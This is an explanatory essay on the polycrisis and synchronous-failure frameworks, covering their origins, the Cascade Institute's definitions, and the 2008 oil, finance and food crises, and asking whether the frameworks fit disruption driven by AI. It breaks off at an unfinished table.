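# Polycrisis and synchronous failure: do these frameworks fit disruption driven by AI?

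## What is a polycrisis, and where does the idea come from?

A polycrisis is a set of causally linked crises in different systems that do more harm together than they would separately. Researchers developed the idea mostly with wars, pandemics, financial crashes and climate change in mind. The rapid growth of artificial intelligence (AI) is now producing problems in security, work, finance and politics at the same time, which raises the question of whether the framework fits them too. The answer depends a good deal on what "polycrisis" means, and people have used the word in quite different ways.

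### From Morin to Davos

The word "polycrisis" comes from the French *polycrise*, a term that began with Edgar Morin, a philosopher and sociologist who worked across disciplines and died in May 2026 (Duchêne, 2026, *Edgar Morin, France's 'intellectual grandfather', dies aged 104*). *From Crisology to Polycrisis*, by Mesnil Duprat, traces the idea to Morin's 1976 essay "Pour une crisologie", which returned to the Greek word *krisis*. For Greek physicians, a crisis was the moment when an illness turned toward death or recovery, so the outcome was open. The term *polycrise* came later, in *Terre-Patrie* (1993), which Morin wrote with Anne Brigitte Kern. Some English-language accounts begin with the book's English translation, *Homeland Earth*, published in 1999.

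Morin and Kern declined to name any one of the world's problems as the most vital. They argued that the most vital problem was the "complex intersolidarity of problems, antagonisms, crises, uncontrollable processes", together with a general crisis of the planet. The French *solidaire* can describe machine parts that are joined so that they move together, and "intersolidarity" is closer to that sense here than to fellow feeling. If problems are connected in this way, nobody can rank them and solve them in order, because each one is part of the conditions under which the others arise. This is more a diagnosis of an age than a testable claim. Morin still used the broad sense in old age. In a Politique Internationale interview, *Polycrises and the quest for a 'new way'*, he spoke of "a tangle of crises" that included a crisis of democracy and humanity's failure to become "Humanity".

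Mark Swilling, a South African sustainability scholar, adopted the word "polycrisis" in 2013 and narrowed it to mean interactions between crises in the global political economy that multiply their overall impact. His definition added the claim that the total harm should be larger than the separate harms would suggest.

European politicians then applied the idea to the European Union alone. The usual reference is to a speech that Jean-Claude Juncker, then President of the European Commission, gave to Greek business leaders in Athens on 21 June 2016. In *Speech by Jean-Claude Juncker at the Annual General Assembly of SEV*, he said that Europe's challenges, among them security threats, the refugee crisis and the British referendum on leaving the EU, had "not only arrived at the same time". "They also feed each other." Juncker was making two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is co-occurrence,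 meaning that crises happen at the same time for whatever reason. The second is amplification, meaning that one crisis makes another more likely or more harmful, and crises can co-occur for years without it.

Morin and Kern invented the word, although scholars of the EU have often credited Juncker with inventing it in 2016, as Zeitlin, Nicoli and Laffan (2019) do in a note. Juncker may have started using it before 2016. He told his Athens audience that he had "often used" it already, and the historian Adam Tooze, in a World Economic Forum interview, dated his adoption of it to "2015, 2016". The word was in use in EU politics by the spring of 2016. On 18 April, two months before Juncker's Athens speech, the Irish president spoke in Dublin of the "poly-crises" facing Europeans, which he said "fuel and amplify one another" (President of Ireland, *Creating a New Moment for the European Union*,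 2016).

Juncker also treated a polycrisis as something that could end. By 2018 he was arguing that the EU had "slowly but surely turned the page" on its polycrisis, according to The Irish Times' *Global threats have evolved from crisis to polycrisis* (2022). Morin probably would not have said this of the condition he had described.

Tooze, who teaches at Columbia University, brought the word to a much larger readership. He borrowed it from Juncker for *Shutdown* (2021), his book on the economics of the pandemic, as Murphy (2024) recounts, and is careful to say that the idea is not his. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both Tooze and researchers at the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, applied it to the interplay of the war, the pandemic and climate change. Like Morin, they used the word on a global scale, but they applied it to a particular series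 of shocks. In *Welcome to the world of the polycrisis* (2022), an essay for the *Financial Times*, Tooze also asked how new this was, recalling that 2008 and 2009 had brought a Russian invasion of Georgia, collapsing banks, failed trade and climate talks and an outbreak of swine flu. He also argues that no single cause explains the present crises, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to apply the word to problems that all stem from AI.

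The word reached business leaders and most policymakers at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2023, where *Time* magazine called it "the buzzword of the day". Its meaning also shifted again. Juncker and Tooze had used it to describe crises already under way, but the World Economic Forum (2023) published its interview with Tooze beside a map of interconnected global risks, with a caption about the rising likelihood of polycrises. A polycrisis was now something that might result from those risks. A backlash against the word followed within weeks.

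Mesnil Duprat complains that the institutions that adopted the word from 2022 on dropped Morin almost completely. Others are more troubled by how many meanings the word has. An essay in Aeon distinguishes "a" polycrisis, a kind of event that one could define and look for in history, from "the" polycrisis, a name for the present. In January 2026 the Stockholm Resilience Centre reported a study which found that the word's several meanings sometimes conflict and could lead to markedly different decisions. The study recommends a return to Morin. But Morin's version is too broad to be much use in testing whether the idea fits AI, because it is hard to say what it would exclude. The Cascade Institute has the most exact definition available.

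### The Cascade Institute and its vocabulary

Thomas Homer-Dixon, a Canadian political scientist, is the institute's executive director and was the lead author of the 2015 paper on "synchronous failure", which explains how slow pressures can make several systems fail at about the same time. According to the Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis* page, the institute's polycrisis programme studies how global crises connect and amplify one another, watches for early warning signs, and is building a systems map to explore plausible futures in 2040. Its partners include the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Most of its work concerns climate, war, economics and politics, but it has also published an assessment of the risks that AI and data centres pose to Canadian financial institutions.

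The institute's researchers use several terms from the study of complex systems. A *system* is a collection of parts whose connections make up a whole with qualities of its own. A bicycle is a system because it can carry a rider, which its parts could not do in a heap. A *global system* is a connected whole of planetary scale that performs one function, such as providing food or energy. The institute's scheme has eight global systems, and its designers present it as one plausible way to divide up a messy reality. Systems exchange energy, goods, information and living things across the boundaries analysts draw between them.

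A *stress* is a slow process that weakens a system's ability to recover from shocks, and a *trigger* is a fast event that pushes a stressed system into crisis. When a car skids, worn tyres might be the stress and a patch of ice the trigger. In the institute's basic model, a crisis needs both, and the trigger multiplies the effect of the stress. In its worked example, the 2008 financial crisis, the stresses built up over years as banks traded opaque securities backed by overvalued houses, which tied their balance sheets together. The trigger was the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which started a cascade of defaults.

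A *feedback loop* is a chain of effects that returns to its own cause and strengthens or weakens it. An amplifying loop occurs when someone holds a microphone too close to its loudspeaker, and the sound comes back louder each time until it becomes a howl. Dampening loops keep most systems steady, as when a thermostat switches the heating off as the room warms.

These pieces fit together in a picture that ecologists use, in which the state of a system is a ball in a bowl. Dampening feedbacks roll the ball back toward the middle. Stress makes the bowl shallower, so a smaller knock will send the ball over the rim. The crisis is the time the ball spends outside, before it rolls back into the old bowl or settles in a new one. If it returns to the old bowl and that bowl is still shallow, another crisis is likely.

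### Taking the definition apart

In 2024 Michael Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and four co-authors defined a global polycrisis as the "causal entanglement of crises in multiple global systems". To qualify, the entanglement must "significantly degrade humanity's prospects".

*Crisis* here means a sudden event, or series of events, that seriously harms many people in a short time. Slavery and imperialism caused immense suffering for centuries, but Lawrence and his co-authors do not count them as crises because they were stable, like a ball at the bottom of a deep bowl. Similarly, if AI slowly and permanently lowered the wages or political influence of most people, the harm could be very large without being a crisis in this sense, though it might well be a stress.

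The harm must also be actual, partly for a political reason. Leaders who declare a crisis are claiming permission to take emergency measures, and they can get it by persuading an audience that a problem such as migration threatens the nation's existence. If a crisis requires harm that has already occurred, people can check the claim against evidence, and it is harder to apply the label only to problems one already wanted to act on.

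Other researchers in the same field define a crisis as a period of high and generally rising risk that calls for urgent decisions. Their example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war and then drew back. It is doubtful that this was a crisis under the institute's definition, because the feared destruction never came. The rival definition applies earlier, while there are still decisions to make, but it also includes any danger that someone can describe persuasively. The choice matters for AI because much of the debate concerns harms that have not happened. The institute's stricter definition suits the question of whether a polycrisis has occurred, but is less helpful to an official who has to act beforehand.

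*Entangled* is the hardest condition to meet. The crises must interact causally, and strongly enough that the harm differs from, and usually exceeds, the sum of what each crisis would have done alone. Suppose a drought alone would reduce a country's welfare by 10 units, and a bank failure alone would do the same. If both strike and the loss is 20, the country has only had two crises at once. But if ruined farmers default on their loans, the bank failure deepens, credit for next year's seed dries up and the loss comes to 30, then the extra 10 comes from the interaction between the crises. Complexity scientists call such an effect *emergent*. Because of this interaction, a government cannot fully repair the banks in this example while ignoring the farms.

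This condition is in some tension with the insistence on actual harm. Researchers can count the losses in a crisis that happened, but to find the extra 10 they have to estimate how much harm the drought would have done if the banks had not failed, which nobody can observe. The definition therefore specifies what a crisis is much more clearly than how to establish that two of them are entangled. Lawrence and his co-authors are confident that the world is in a polycrisis now, but they admit that exactly how its crises connect remains unclear.

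A list of crises is not a polycrisis unless the crises are connected. Lawrence and his co-authors agree with critics that the prefix "poly-" adds little if the word covers any coincidence of crises or simply stands for all the world's ills. They also dislike the phrase "perfect storm" because it suggests that the coincidence is only bad luck. Tooze's string of events from 2008 and 2009, from the war in Georgia to swine flu, is only a list until someone shows how the war and the virus were connected. Lawrence and his co-authors count the same period as an earlier polycrisis because the financial crash interacted with constraints on the supply of oil and long-standing stresses in food production, and together these caused bankruptcies, jumps in food prices and political unrest in many countries. They also count the oil shocks of the 1970s and the stagnation and inflation that followed, though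 they accept that some would dispute whether either case was truly global.

Two parts of the definition are imprecise. Lawrence and his co-authors acknowledge that they leave the threshold of harm somewhat ambiguous. The meaning of "multiple global systems" also depends on how one divides the systems. Their own survey of a changing world places AI under a single heading, as a revolution in the information system with implications for employment, decision-making and security. An analyst could therefore count a series of AI-related problems as one system in upheaval or several systems in crisis, depending partly on how they divide the systems.

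### How a polycrisis differs from a risk

Three related terms contain the word "risk", so they refer to harm that might occur. *Systemic risk* is the probability that an entire system will break down, rather than just one part of it. A bank's shareholders face the ordinary risk that their bank will fail, while the systemic risk is the chance that its failure will bring down the banking system. Systemic risk is the concept closest to polycrisis, and the institute took from it the idea that a disturbance can spread through a whole system and then into another. But researchers who study systemic risk usually look at only one or two systems, whereas a polycrisis involves several and refers to harm that is already spreading between them.

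A polycrisis differs from a *catastrophic risk* or an *existential risk* mainly in severity. A common threshold for catastrophe is the death of 10 to 25 percent of humanity, or the collapse of civilisation. Lawrence and his co-authors use "existential risk" to mean one that could extinguish humanity. A polycrisis could become as bad as either, but a broad and lasting decline in the quality of life would be enough, even with few immediate deaths.

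Whether something is a polycrisis depends on the number of crises as well as their severity. An asteroid that killed everyone on impact would be an existential catastrophe but not a polycrisis, because it would be one event. The distinction is less clear if people survive the impact, but harvests then fail and wars begin over the remaining food. Much of the writing on AI danger concerns existential risk, often with a single powerful system as the cause. A polycrisis driven by AI might instead consist of, for example, lost jobs, failing lenders and a disputed election, none of them close to fatal for humanity, but each making the next one worse.

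## How does synchronous failure happen?

The Cascade Institute's definition of a polycrisis doesn't explain why several systems should fail at about the same time. In *Synchronous failure*, Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015) proposed that slow pressures with related origins overload several systems together, and the resulting crises then combine and spread.

The eleven co-authors built on earlier work, including Homer-Dixon's book *The Upside of Down* (2006), which discussed synchronous failure and drew on older theories that societies break down when demands on them exceed what they can handle. In *Are We Entering an Era of Concatenated Global Crises?*, Biggs, Biggs and colleagues (2011) described shocks that emerge almost together, spread quickly and interact across the globe. They proposed two mechanisms. First, global drivers such as climate change are gaining strength relative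 to local ones, so distant places change together. Second, connectivity lets a local disturbance spread and can turn one country's remedy into another's problem. For example, when Vietnam encouraged farmers to grow coffee, the world price fell and coffee-growing communities in Mexico suffered.

Global drivers can make two regions fail together even if neither affects the other, whereas connectivity involves some contact between them. The 2015 paper combines both mechanisms, which makes its account more realistic but also makes it harder to tell which mechanism caused a particular failure.

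### Three deep causes

Homer-Dixon and his co-authors begin with three long-term trends. The first is the growth of economic activity relative to nature. By their figures, the world economy has grown nearly twentyfold since the 1950s, while the resources it takes from nature and the waste it returns have grown about sevenfold. Cheaply extracted oil has become scarcer, extreme heat has become more common, and most fisheries are in trouble.

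The second trend is greater connectivity. The links that carry goods, energy and information between people and organisations have become denser and faster. The third is greater homogeneity, as institutions, technologies and farming methods around the world have become more alike. Firms that want economies of scale adopt the same processes and cut spare capacity. Connectivity and homogeneity reinforce each other, because similar things are easier to connect and connected things tend to become more alike.

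These trends put several stresses on societies at once and help disruptions spread. They also reduce societies' ability to cope, because managers of power grids or financial networks struggle to understand, let alone control, systems that have become so complicated. And they leave less of the world unaffected and able to help. When the Soviet Union collapsed, most other countries could still lend money or expertise, which might not be possible in a crisis that reached nearly everyone.

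Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that connectivity also has benefits. A town that loses its harvest can buy grain from elsewhere, and good ideas spread through the same links as panics. Their argument therefore depends on the harms of connectivity outweighing its benefits, but they don't try to measure the net effect.

They also suggest that dense links between similar parts tend to make systems move in unison, although they concede that the causes of synchronisation are not fully understood. For example, if a hundred banks hold the same assets and use the same model of risk, a fall in prices may lead them all to sell on the same day, pushing prices down further. Banks with different assets and models would be less likely to sell at the same time.

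### From stress to crisis

The trends do their damage through three processes. Homer-Dixon and colleagues call the first "long fuse big bang". Stress builds slowly in a system, with little visible effect, until it exceeds the system's coping capacity and the system's behaviour changes abruptly. They express the condition, which they call overload, as a ratio:

stress ÷ coping capacity > 1

A hospital with 100 beds can take 80 patients, or 99, without much trouble, but at 101 it has to turn someone away. The ratio of stress to capacity can also pass one without any rise in stress. If illness among the nurses leaves only 75 beds in use, 80 patients are too many.

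Part of this idea comes from political science. Samuel Huntington argued that a society becomes unstable when political participation outgrows the institutions meant to channel it. The other part comes from the study of complex systems, which describes two kinds of sudden change. A system may tip from one state to another, like a ball leaving its bowl, or it may release energy built up over a long time, as in an avalanche. In some systems that release energy this way, small releases are common and very large ones are rare but always possible.

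The ratio requires valid and independent measures of both stress and coping capacity, as the co-authors specify. A hospital can count its beds, but researchers have no agreed unit for the coping capacity of a financial system. If analysts infer that stress exceeded capacity only from the fact that the system collapsed, the ratio doesn't explain the collapse. It is also unclear whether overload is enough by itself. In the paper's definition, the abrupt shift occurs once the ratio passes one, but in its larger scheme an overloaded system still needs a trigger. One way to reconcile the two is to treat the trigger as the last addition of stress or as a sudden loss of capacity.

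In the second process, "simultaneous stresses", two or more stresses combine inside one system. They may share causes or affect each other, and in a closely connected world they will seldom be fully independent. Their effects may add or multiply, and what a government should do depends largely on which of these happens.

Suppose a system can cope with 10 units of stress. If two stresses add, a stress of 12 causes overload even when the other is zero, so either could be sufficient. Two stresses of 6 would also cause overload, although neither would do so alone. The paper treats an additive relationship as a logical "or", which somewhat neglects this case. If the stresses multiply, 4 and 3 produce 12 and the system fails, but 12 and zero produce zero, so both stresses must be present. The paper's example is a disease carried by insects, which needs both the pathogen and the insect. A country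 that eliminates its mosquitoes can therefore stop malaria without eliminating the parasite. If stresses add, removing one may not be enough to prevent overload.

Real cases can mix the two forms, so that a system fails when it faces either of two stresses together with a third. One stress can also hide another. For example, sulphate pollution over a region reflects sunlight and can mask the warming caused by carbon dioxide, so the combined effect looks milder than that of carbon dioxide alone.

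The third process is the "ramifying cascade". A severe shock to one part of a tightly linked network disrupts its neighbours, which disrupt theirs, and the harm spreads far from where it began. A factory that keeps a month of spare parts can survive a week without deliveries, but if every factory keeps only a day's supply, one closed port may stop production in several countries.

### A slow stage and a fast stage

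The paper arranges these processes in two stages. In the first, which can last for decades, stresses build up in systems that are still largely separate, such as energy and finance, and overload each of them. Triggers then turn the overload into crises. In the second stage, these crises combine and spread through the global network within months or weeks. Simultaneous stresses combine in both stages, first as slow pressures and then as open crises.

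This scheme gives two reasons for the crises to coincide. First, many systems share the same deep causes, which would tend to put them under stress over the same period. Second, systems that influence each other come to reach their critical points together. Homer-Dixon and colleagues attribute the timing mainly to this interaction. That is a stronger claim than saying the systems share causes, and their main evidence for it is the events of 2008.

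### Oil and finance in 2008

In 2008, the year of the financial crash, the price of oil rose from $90 to nearly $150 a barrel between January and June, then fell below $50 by the end of December. Homer-Dixon and colleagues treat the crash and the oil price swing as parts of one "financial-energy" crisis.

In their account, three stresses had been building in the energy system since the mid-1990s. Demand for liquid fuels grew by one or two percent a year, led by China and India. More of the world's oil came from fields past their peak. New oil also took more energy to find and extract, so each barrel yielded less surplus energy. Together, these stresses left the market with little slack, so a small disturbance could move the price sharply.

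Stresses were building in finance over the same years. Governments had encouraged credit growth and loosened regulation. The trade in opaque mortgage securities increasingly separated investors from the houses that backed their investments, and rating agencies gave the highest grade to very poor securities. The largest banks grew larger and came to hold similar assets.

The two systems also influenced each other. Easy credit fed economic growth, especially in Asia, which raised demand for oil. It later gave speculators money to bet on oil prices. In the other direction, the cheap oil of the late 1980s and 1990s had lowered transport costs, which helped firms spread their supply chains across the world and tied economies more closely together.

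According to this account, both systems were overloaded by mid-2008. Banks could not write off bad mortgage debt quickly enough. Higher oil prices normally increase supply and discourage driving, but now they were also attracting speculators, who pushed prices even higher.

The paper then suggests that the fast stage may have begun with a rise in petrol prices. Builders had put up vast suburbs in California, Nevada, Arizona and Florida, where many residents had little money to spare and commutes of two hours or more. These suburbs made sense only while petrol was cheap. When petrol passed $4 a gallon in early June 2008, more households could not afford to live there, and fewer buyers wanted to replace them. Mortgage defaults soared, and the securities that depended on those mortgages lost much of their value.

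Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September, though the paper puts this in late September. Banks and companies around the world no longer knew what their own securities were worth or whether the firms they dealt with were solvent, and many stopped doing business with one another. Trade collapsed, and the economy of every major region began to shrink. To stop the decline, central banks had to provide trillions of dollars and governments had to nationalise many failing firms.

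As the world economy contracted, demand for oil fell, and the price dropped by nearly $100 a barrel in three months. The financial crisis therefore dampened the oil-price crisis, even though the paper presents the whole episode as crises making one another worse.

### Did petrol prices set off the crash?

Homer-Dixon and colleagues write that researchers have reached no consensus on the trigger, and that the second stage "may have begun" in the suburbs. The Cascade Institute's later worked example names the collapse of Lehman Brothers as the trigger, but in the 2015 version that collapse comes well into the cascade. The choice of trigger seems to depend partly on where an account begins.

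The dates are a serious problem for the suburban version. According to *Origins of the Crisis*, a history by the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, defaults on subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) began to rise in late 2005. House prices peaked in mid-2006, after mortgage rates had risen by more than a percentage point in a year. Rating agencies downgraded mortgage securities and similar products more than 8,000 times in 2007, eight times as often as the year before. By the spring of 2008, before petrol reached $4, the subprime industry had "essentially collapsed".

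The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crash for the US government, also described the collapse of the housing bubble as the spark. It blamed the bubble on low interest rates, easy credit, scant regulation and toxic mortgages, and did not list oil among the causes.

But oil prices had been rising for years, so they could have hurt the suburbs well before June 2008. This is closer to what the paper's own source shows. That source, the economist Hamilton (2009), relied on data that Joe Cortright had gathered in five American metropolitan areas. In 2007, house prices there tended to rise slightly near the centre and fall significantly where commutes were long, and foreclosures increased with distance from the centre. These figures suggest that expensive petrol was doing gradual damage, but they can't show that $4 petrol set off a wave of defaults in the summer of 2008.

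Wu, Sexton and Zilberman (2019) make the strongest case for the link between petrol prices and the housing crisis in *Energy price shocks, household location patterns and housing crises*. In their model, an unexpected rise in petrol prices makes commuting more expensive and lowers the value of homes far from the centre. In Oregon State University's *Economists say that high gas prices triggered the housing crisis in 2007*, Wu and his co-authors accept that lax lending inflated the housing bubble but argue that rising petrol prices burst it. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Shock Therapy for the Homeowner*, they also found, using data from 30,434 postal areas, that homes farther from city centres had lost more value. For the poorest fifth of households, a typical commute from the suburbs would have taken 41 percent of spending by 2008.

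The location of the problem loans fits the petrol explanation, but it would fit others too. Arizona, California, Florida and Nevada had the most problem loans, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Graphics* page. The 2015 paper singles out the same four states, but they were also main sites of the housing bubble. If lenders made their riskiest loans on new houses at the edge of town, those houses would have lost the most value whatever happened to petrol prices.

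Estimates of the size of the effect also give the theory little support. Larson and Zhao (2016), in *Oil Prices and Urban Housing Demand*, found that a 50 percent rise in the oil price lowers suburban house prices, relative to those nearer the centre, by 1.2 percent after three years and 2 percent after six. They regard this as a lower bound. Oil rose from $41 a barrel in July 2004 to $134 in June 2008, roughly three successive 50 percent rises. Tripling their estimates gives a relative fall of about 4 percent after three years and 6 percent after six, but house prices across the United States fell by more than 30 percent. Molloy and Shan (2013), in *The Effect of Gasoline Prices on Household Location*, found that higher petrol prices reduced building in places with long commutes but did not significantly change house prices.

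A rise in petrol prices that barely affects the average household may still cause a family with nothing left at the end of the month to default. Brookings' *Do gasoline prices affect residential property values* cites research linking spikes in petrol prices to missed mortgage payments. Petrol prices therefore probably worsened the defaults, but are much less likely to have started them.

Oil may have done more damage by turning slow growth into a recession. Hamilton argued that the oil shock did this mainly because Americans bought fewer large cars and became gloomier about the economy. Between May and July 2008, sales of American-built light trucks, including sport utility vehicles, fell by more than 25 percent from a year earlier, while sales of American-built cars fell by only 7 percent. Housing had slowed the economy about as much before the recession as it did in the recession's first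 year, so something else must have changed. Lost income then pushed more households into default until the solvency of the financial system was in doubt. Hamilton called it "a matter of conjecture" whether the financial collapse would have happened without the recession. The economists who discussed his paper were divided. David Romer thought he had overstated the role of oil, and Robert Gordon objected that he had left out the housing bubble as a cause.

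Lutz Kilian's comment on the same paper matters most for synchronous failure. Kilian agreed that oil had hurt the American economy, but he saw its price as a symptom of deeper shocks. By his estimates, the price rise after 2002 came almost entirely from unexpectedly strong growth in the world economy, especially in Asia. He suggested that loose American monetary policy, or a failure to restrain the financial and housing markets, may have sustained that growth. If so, easy money could have inflated both house and oil prices. The two would then have risen and crashed in the same period mostly because they shared a cause, and less because one affected the other.

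Homer-Dixon and colleagues include easy credit in their account, so this doesn't refute them, but it changes what their main case supports. There is good evidence that finance and energy shared causes and that the financial crash spread around the world. The evidence that the energy and financial crises triggered each other is considerably weaker.

### The food crisis of the same year

The links between systems are easier to trace in the paper's other case, food. The average world price of food nearly doubled between 2006 and mid-2008. Several stresses had been building: good new farmland was running short, extra fertiliser and machinery were bringing smaller gains, and a larger and richer population wanted more food, including more meat. Climate change was also beginning to cause more droughts.

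Higher oil prices made this worse in at least two ways. They raised the cost of growing food, because farmers had come to depend on fuel and fertiliser. They also made it more profitable to turn crops into fuel, which laws in the United States and Europe encouraged. Farmers could now sell maize for either food or fuel, which tied the two prices together.

Grain stocks were already low when shocks such as a long Australian drought hit. India, Vietnam and other countries then restricted exports to protect their own people, which left less grain for everyone else. These restrictions were a major cause of the rise in rice prices, which Biggs and colleagues put at 255 percent between 2004 and 2008. Riots broke out in dozens of poor countries, while in the United States consumer food prices rose by only 5 or 6 percent a year.

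This is a better example of amplification than the suburban mortgages, because each step has a known mechanism and the export bans followed directly from the shortage they worsened. Some steps remain uncertain, though. For example, studies differ on whether speculation in food markets had much effect.

Because energy plays a part in both cases, Homer-Dixon and colleagues suggest that the finance, energy and food crises could count as a single failure of three systems. They provisionally hypothesise that the global energy system synchronises the others, which would make energy both a system in crisis and a common driver of crises elsewhere. No research programme had yet studied energy, food, water, climate and finance together, and in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A new landscape of global crises* (2015), co-author Carl Folke called for more work on how they connect.

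### What the co-authors expect of future crises

Homer-Dixon and colleagues expect future crises to differ from past ones in four ways. More of them will have biophysical origins, starting partly from the use of natural resources or damage to natural systems. They will also involve more systems at once, reach more of the world and develop faster. This combination worries them because a fast, global crisis could push a system into a new state for at least a human lifetime. The biophysical property is an obvious problem for applying this account to AI-driven disruption, but the other three may fit.

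Two crises from one year cannot establish a trend. The Great Depression and the Second World War were also global, though the paper argues that such events used to be rare. For future work, it proposes using its definition of a crisis to list the crises of the past century and check whether they have become more frequent or changed in kind.

They also consider an objection from optimists, who think the framework underestimates people. Crises have often led societies to invent, reorganise and end up better off than before, and science and global communication should make people better at this than their ancestors were. On this view, overload is temporary because it prompts people to make the changes that relieve it.

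The events of 2008 give the objection some support. Farmers responded to high prices, and the main exporters of wheat and maize raised production by 25 to 30 percent the following year. Governments also remembered what inaction had done in the early 1930s and acted together to rescue the banks, which Biggs and colleagues count as learning from an earlier crisis.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues reply that humanity is getting better at solving its problems, but the problems are also growing more severe and complex. They don't claim to know which will outpace the other. People have failed to learn from many past crises, or have responded with the wrong kind of innovation. Markets drive much innovation, but they reward it poorly when everyone shares the benefit, as with a stable climate. A society that learns only by suffering a crisis also needs to have enough left afterward to rebuild.

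The race is a claim about how the overload ratio changes over time. Suppose stress stands at 80 percent of coping capacity. If stress grows by 5 percent a year and capacity by 3 percent, the ratio passes one in the twelfth year, even though people get better at coping every year. If capacity grows by 5 percent and stress by 3 percent, overload never happens. Optimists are in effect assuming that capacity will grow fast enough, but nobody can test that assumption without the measures that the ratio lacks.

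Speed is one problem for the optimists' position. High prices did increase the grain supply, but farmers had to plant and harvest first, while an export ban could take effect at once. In 2010, drought and heat damaged the Russian harvest, and Russia banned grain exports. Within weeks the price of key grains had surged, and by the last quarter world food prices had passed their 2008 level.

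## How do crises in different systems cause or worsen one another?

Russia banned grain exports in 2010 after a drought, which sharply raised grain prices in countries that had no drought. The Cascade Institute developed the Stress-Trigger-Crisis model to trace such links more exactly. It separates each crisis into its slow causes (stresses), its fast cause (the trigger) and the disorder that follows, so researchers can identify which part of one crisis affects which part of another.

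### How a single system goes into crisis

In *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis*, Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon (2024) use the ecologists' picture of a ball in a bowl, which they call a basin, and add time scales. Stresses make the basin shallower over years or decades, and a trigger knocks the ball out within seconds to weeks.

Suppose the ball's position represents the number of patients in a country's hospitals. It moves every winter and spring without leaving the basin. But if the hospitals have been losing nurses for a decade, a wave of infection that they would once have absorbed may push the ball out of the basin.

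Lawrence and his co-authors call a push a shock, rather than a trigger, if it fails to move the ball out of its basin. The same wave of infection could therefore be a shock in one decade and a trigger in the next. Analysts can often identify a trigger only afterwards, so the model is better at explaining crises than at forecasting them. The institute responds by concentrating on stresses, which change slowly enough to track. Lawrence and his co-authors argue that if stresses keep growing, some trigger will almost inevitably come along. They criticise Canadian leaders who blamed the record wildfires of 2023 on lightning and unattended campfires, which have always started fires, and ignored what had made the forests so ready to burn. Their point about wildfires is fair, but a prediction that some trigger will eventually arrive is hard to refute unless it includes a date.

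Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025) apply the model to Covid-19 in *Global Systemic Stresses*. The trigger was the virus's jump to humans and its rapid spread among them. The stresses included growing contact between people and animals, fast global transport and the poor condition of many healthcare facilities. Health systems could have settled into lasting collapse or into a new state of much better preparation. Instead they returned to roughly their earlier state, but with exhausted staff and more misinformation about vaccines, so a smaller shock could now push them out of it.

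The model leaves a gap between triggers, which last weeks at most, and stresses, which last years at least. The 2024 guide classifies the pandemic's supply-chain disruptions as triggers, although they lasted well over a year. AI is also hard to classify. The 2025 report lists its spread among 14 global stresses, but AI capabilities can change a great deal in a few months.

### Six kinds of interaction

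The institute's researchers describe six ways in which stresses, triggers and crises in different systems can interact. Their main example is how the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change affect one another.

Two systems may share a stress. Climate heating strains farming and harms people's health, so farms and hospitals could both fall into crisis in the same decade without affecting each other. Systems may also share a trigger, as when Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and the sanctions that followed set off crises in energy and food.

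Common stresses and common triggers can explain why crises co-occur even when the crises don't amplify one another. The 2024 guide reduces the six types to four. It groups common stresses with stresses that act on one another, and no longer lists common triggers as a separate type. This makes the scheme easier to use, but makes it harder to distinguish systems that share a cause from systems that affect each other.

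In the remaining four types, something in one system acts on another. Stresses can interact, as food insecurity and poverty do. A family that spends most of its income on food has little left for school fees or a small business, so it stays poor and struggles to afford food the next year.

A stress in one system can also produce a trigger in another. As climate heating disrupts habitats, people come into contact with unfamiliar animals more often, which makes a new virus more likely to jump to humans and start a pandemic. This example is weaker as an explanation of how Covid-19 began, because the origin of that virus is still disputed.

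A crisis in one system can change the stresses or triggers in another. The pandemic deepened economic inequality, which is a stress. The institute's researchers say that heavy government spending in response to the pandemic triggered inflation.

Finally, two crises already under way can alter each other. A security crisis such as the war in Ukraine can draw attention and money away from climate policy, while climate change can intensify conflicts over resources and drive people to migrate. But the war also gave European governments a reason to replace Russian gas with wind and solar power, which should slow climate change. It can therefore be hard to tell whether one crisis worsens or eases another.

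### Domino effects and feedback loops

These interactions can form chains, which the institute draws as domino diagrams. Time runs left to right, and every arrow leads from a cause to a later effect. Lawrence and colleagues build their diagram of the pandemic, the war and climate change in three stages.

The account starts with growing contact between humans and animals, which led to the transfer of a virus. Fast global transport turned the outbreak into a pandemic. In the second stage, the pandemic disrupted supply chains, and these disruptions combined with existing economic stresses to cause global inflation. In the third, the war worsened inflation by adding to the disruption and to commodity shortages, and extreme weather deepened the shortages.

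On the right-hand side of the diagram, which covers the future, inflation leads to bank failures and a financial crisis, harvests fail in several major farming regions, and famine and civil violence follow. Lawrence and his co-authors present these events as possibilities, but draw them with the same kinds of shapes and arrows as events that had already happened.

Several arrows lead to inflation, but Lawrence and his co-authors warn that arrows alone cannot show whether each cause was enough by itself or all of them were needed. A government that wanted to prevent inflation would need to know which, just as it would need to know whether stresses add or multiply.

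Unlike a domino effect, which runs in one direction, a feedback loop comes back to its starting point. During the pandemic, infections overwhelmed hospitals, and struggling hospitals then made the pandemic worse. The guide's larger example starts with economic turmoil, which helps nationalist leaders take power. These leaders cut their countries' ties with the world economy, which causes more turmoil, and they strengthen their position by blaming it on foreigners or internal enemies. As their governments withdraw from international cooperation, climate policy weakens. Extreme weather then drives more people to migrate, and the reaction against migrants brings more nationalists to power.

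Loops of this kind can leave governments unable to resolve either crisis without first resolving the other. Each step in the nationalism example is plausible, but a loop of six or seven steps breaks if any one of them fails, and the claim that extreme weather causes mass migration to rich countries is fairly speculative. The guide's diagrams also include only amplifying loops, so they tend to make the world look less stable than it is. Lawrence and his co-authors say that more advanced versions would add dampening loops.

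### How links multiply harm

Two equations can show how much difference the links make. They are this reference's own illustration and do not come from the Cascade Institute:

x = s1 + a·y

y = s2 + b·x

Here x and y are the total harm from each of two crises, and s1 and s2 are the harm each would do alone. The number a is the harm added to the first crisis by each unit of harm from the second, and b is the same effect in the other direction. Positive values mean amplification and negative values mean dampening. In every row of the table, s1 and s2 are both 1, so the crises would do 2 units of harm in total if neither affected the other.

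| Links between the crises | a | b | x | y | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
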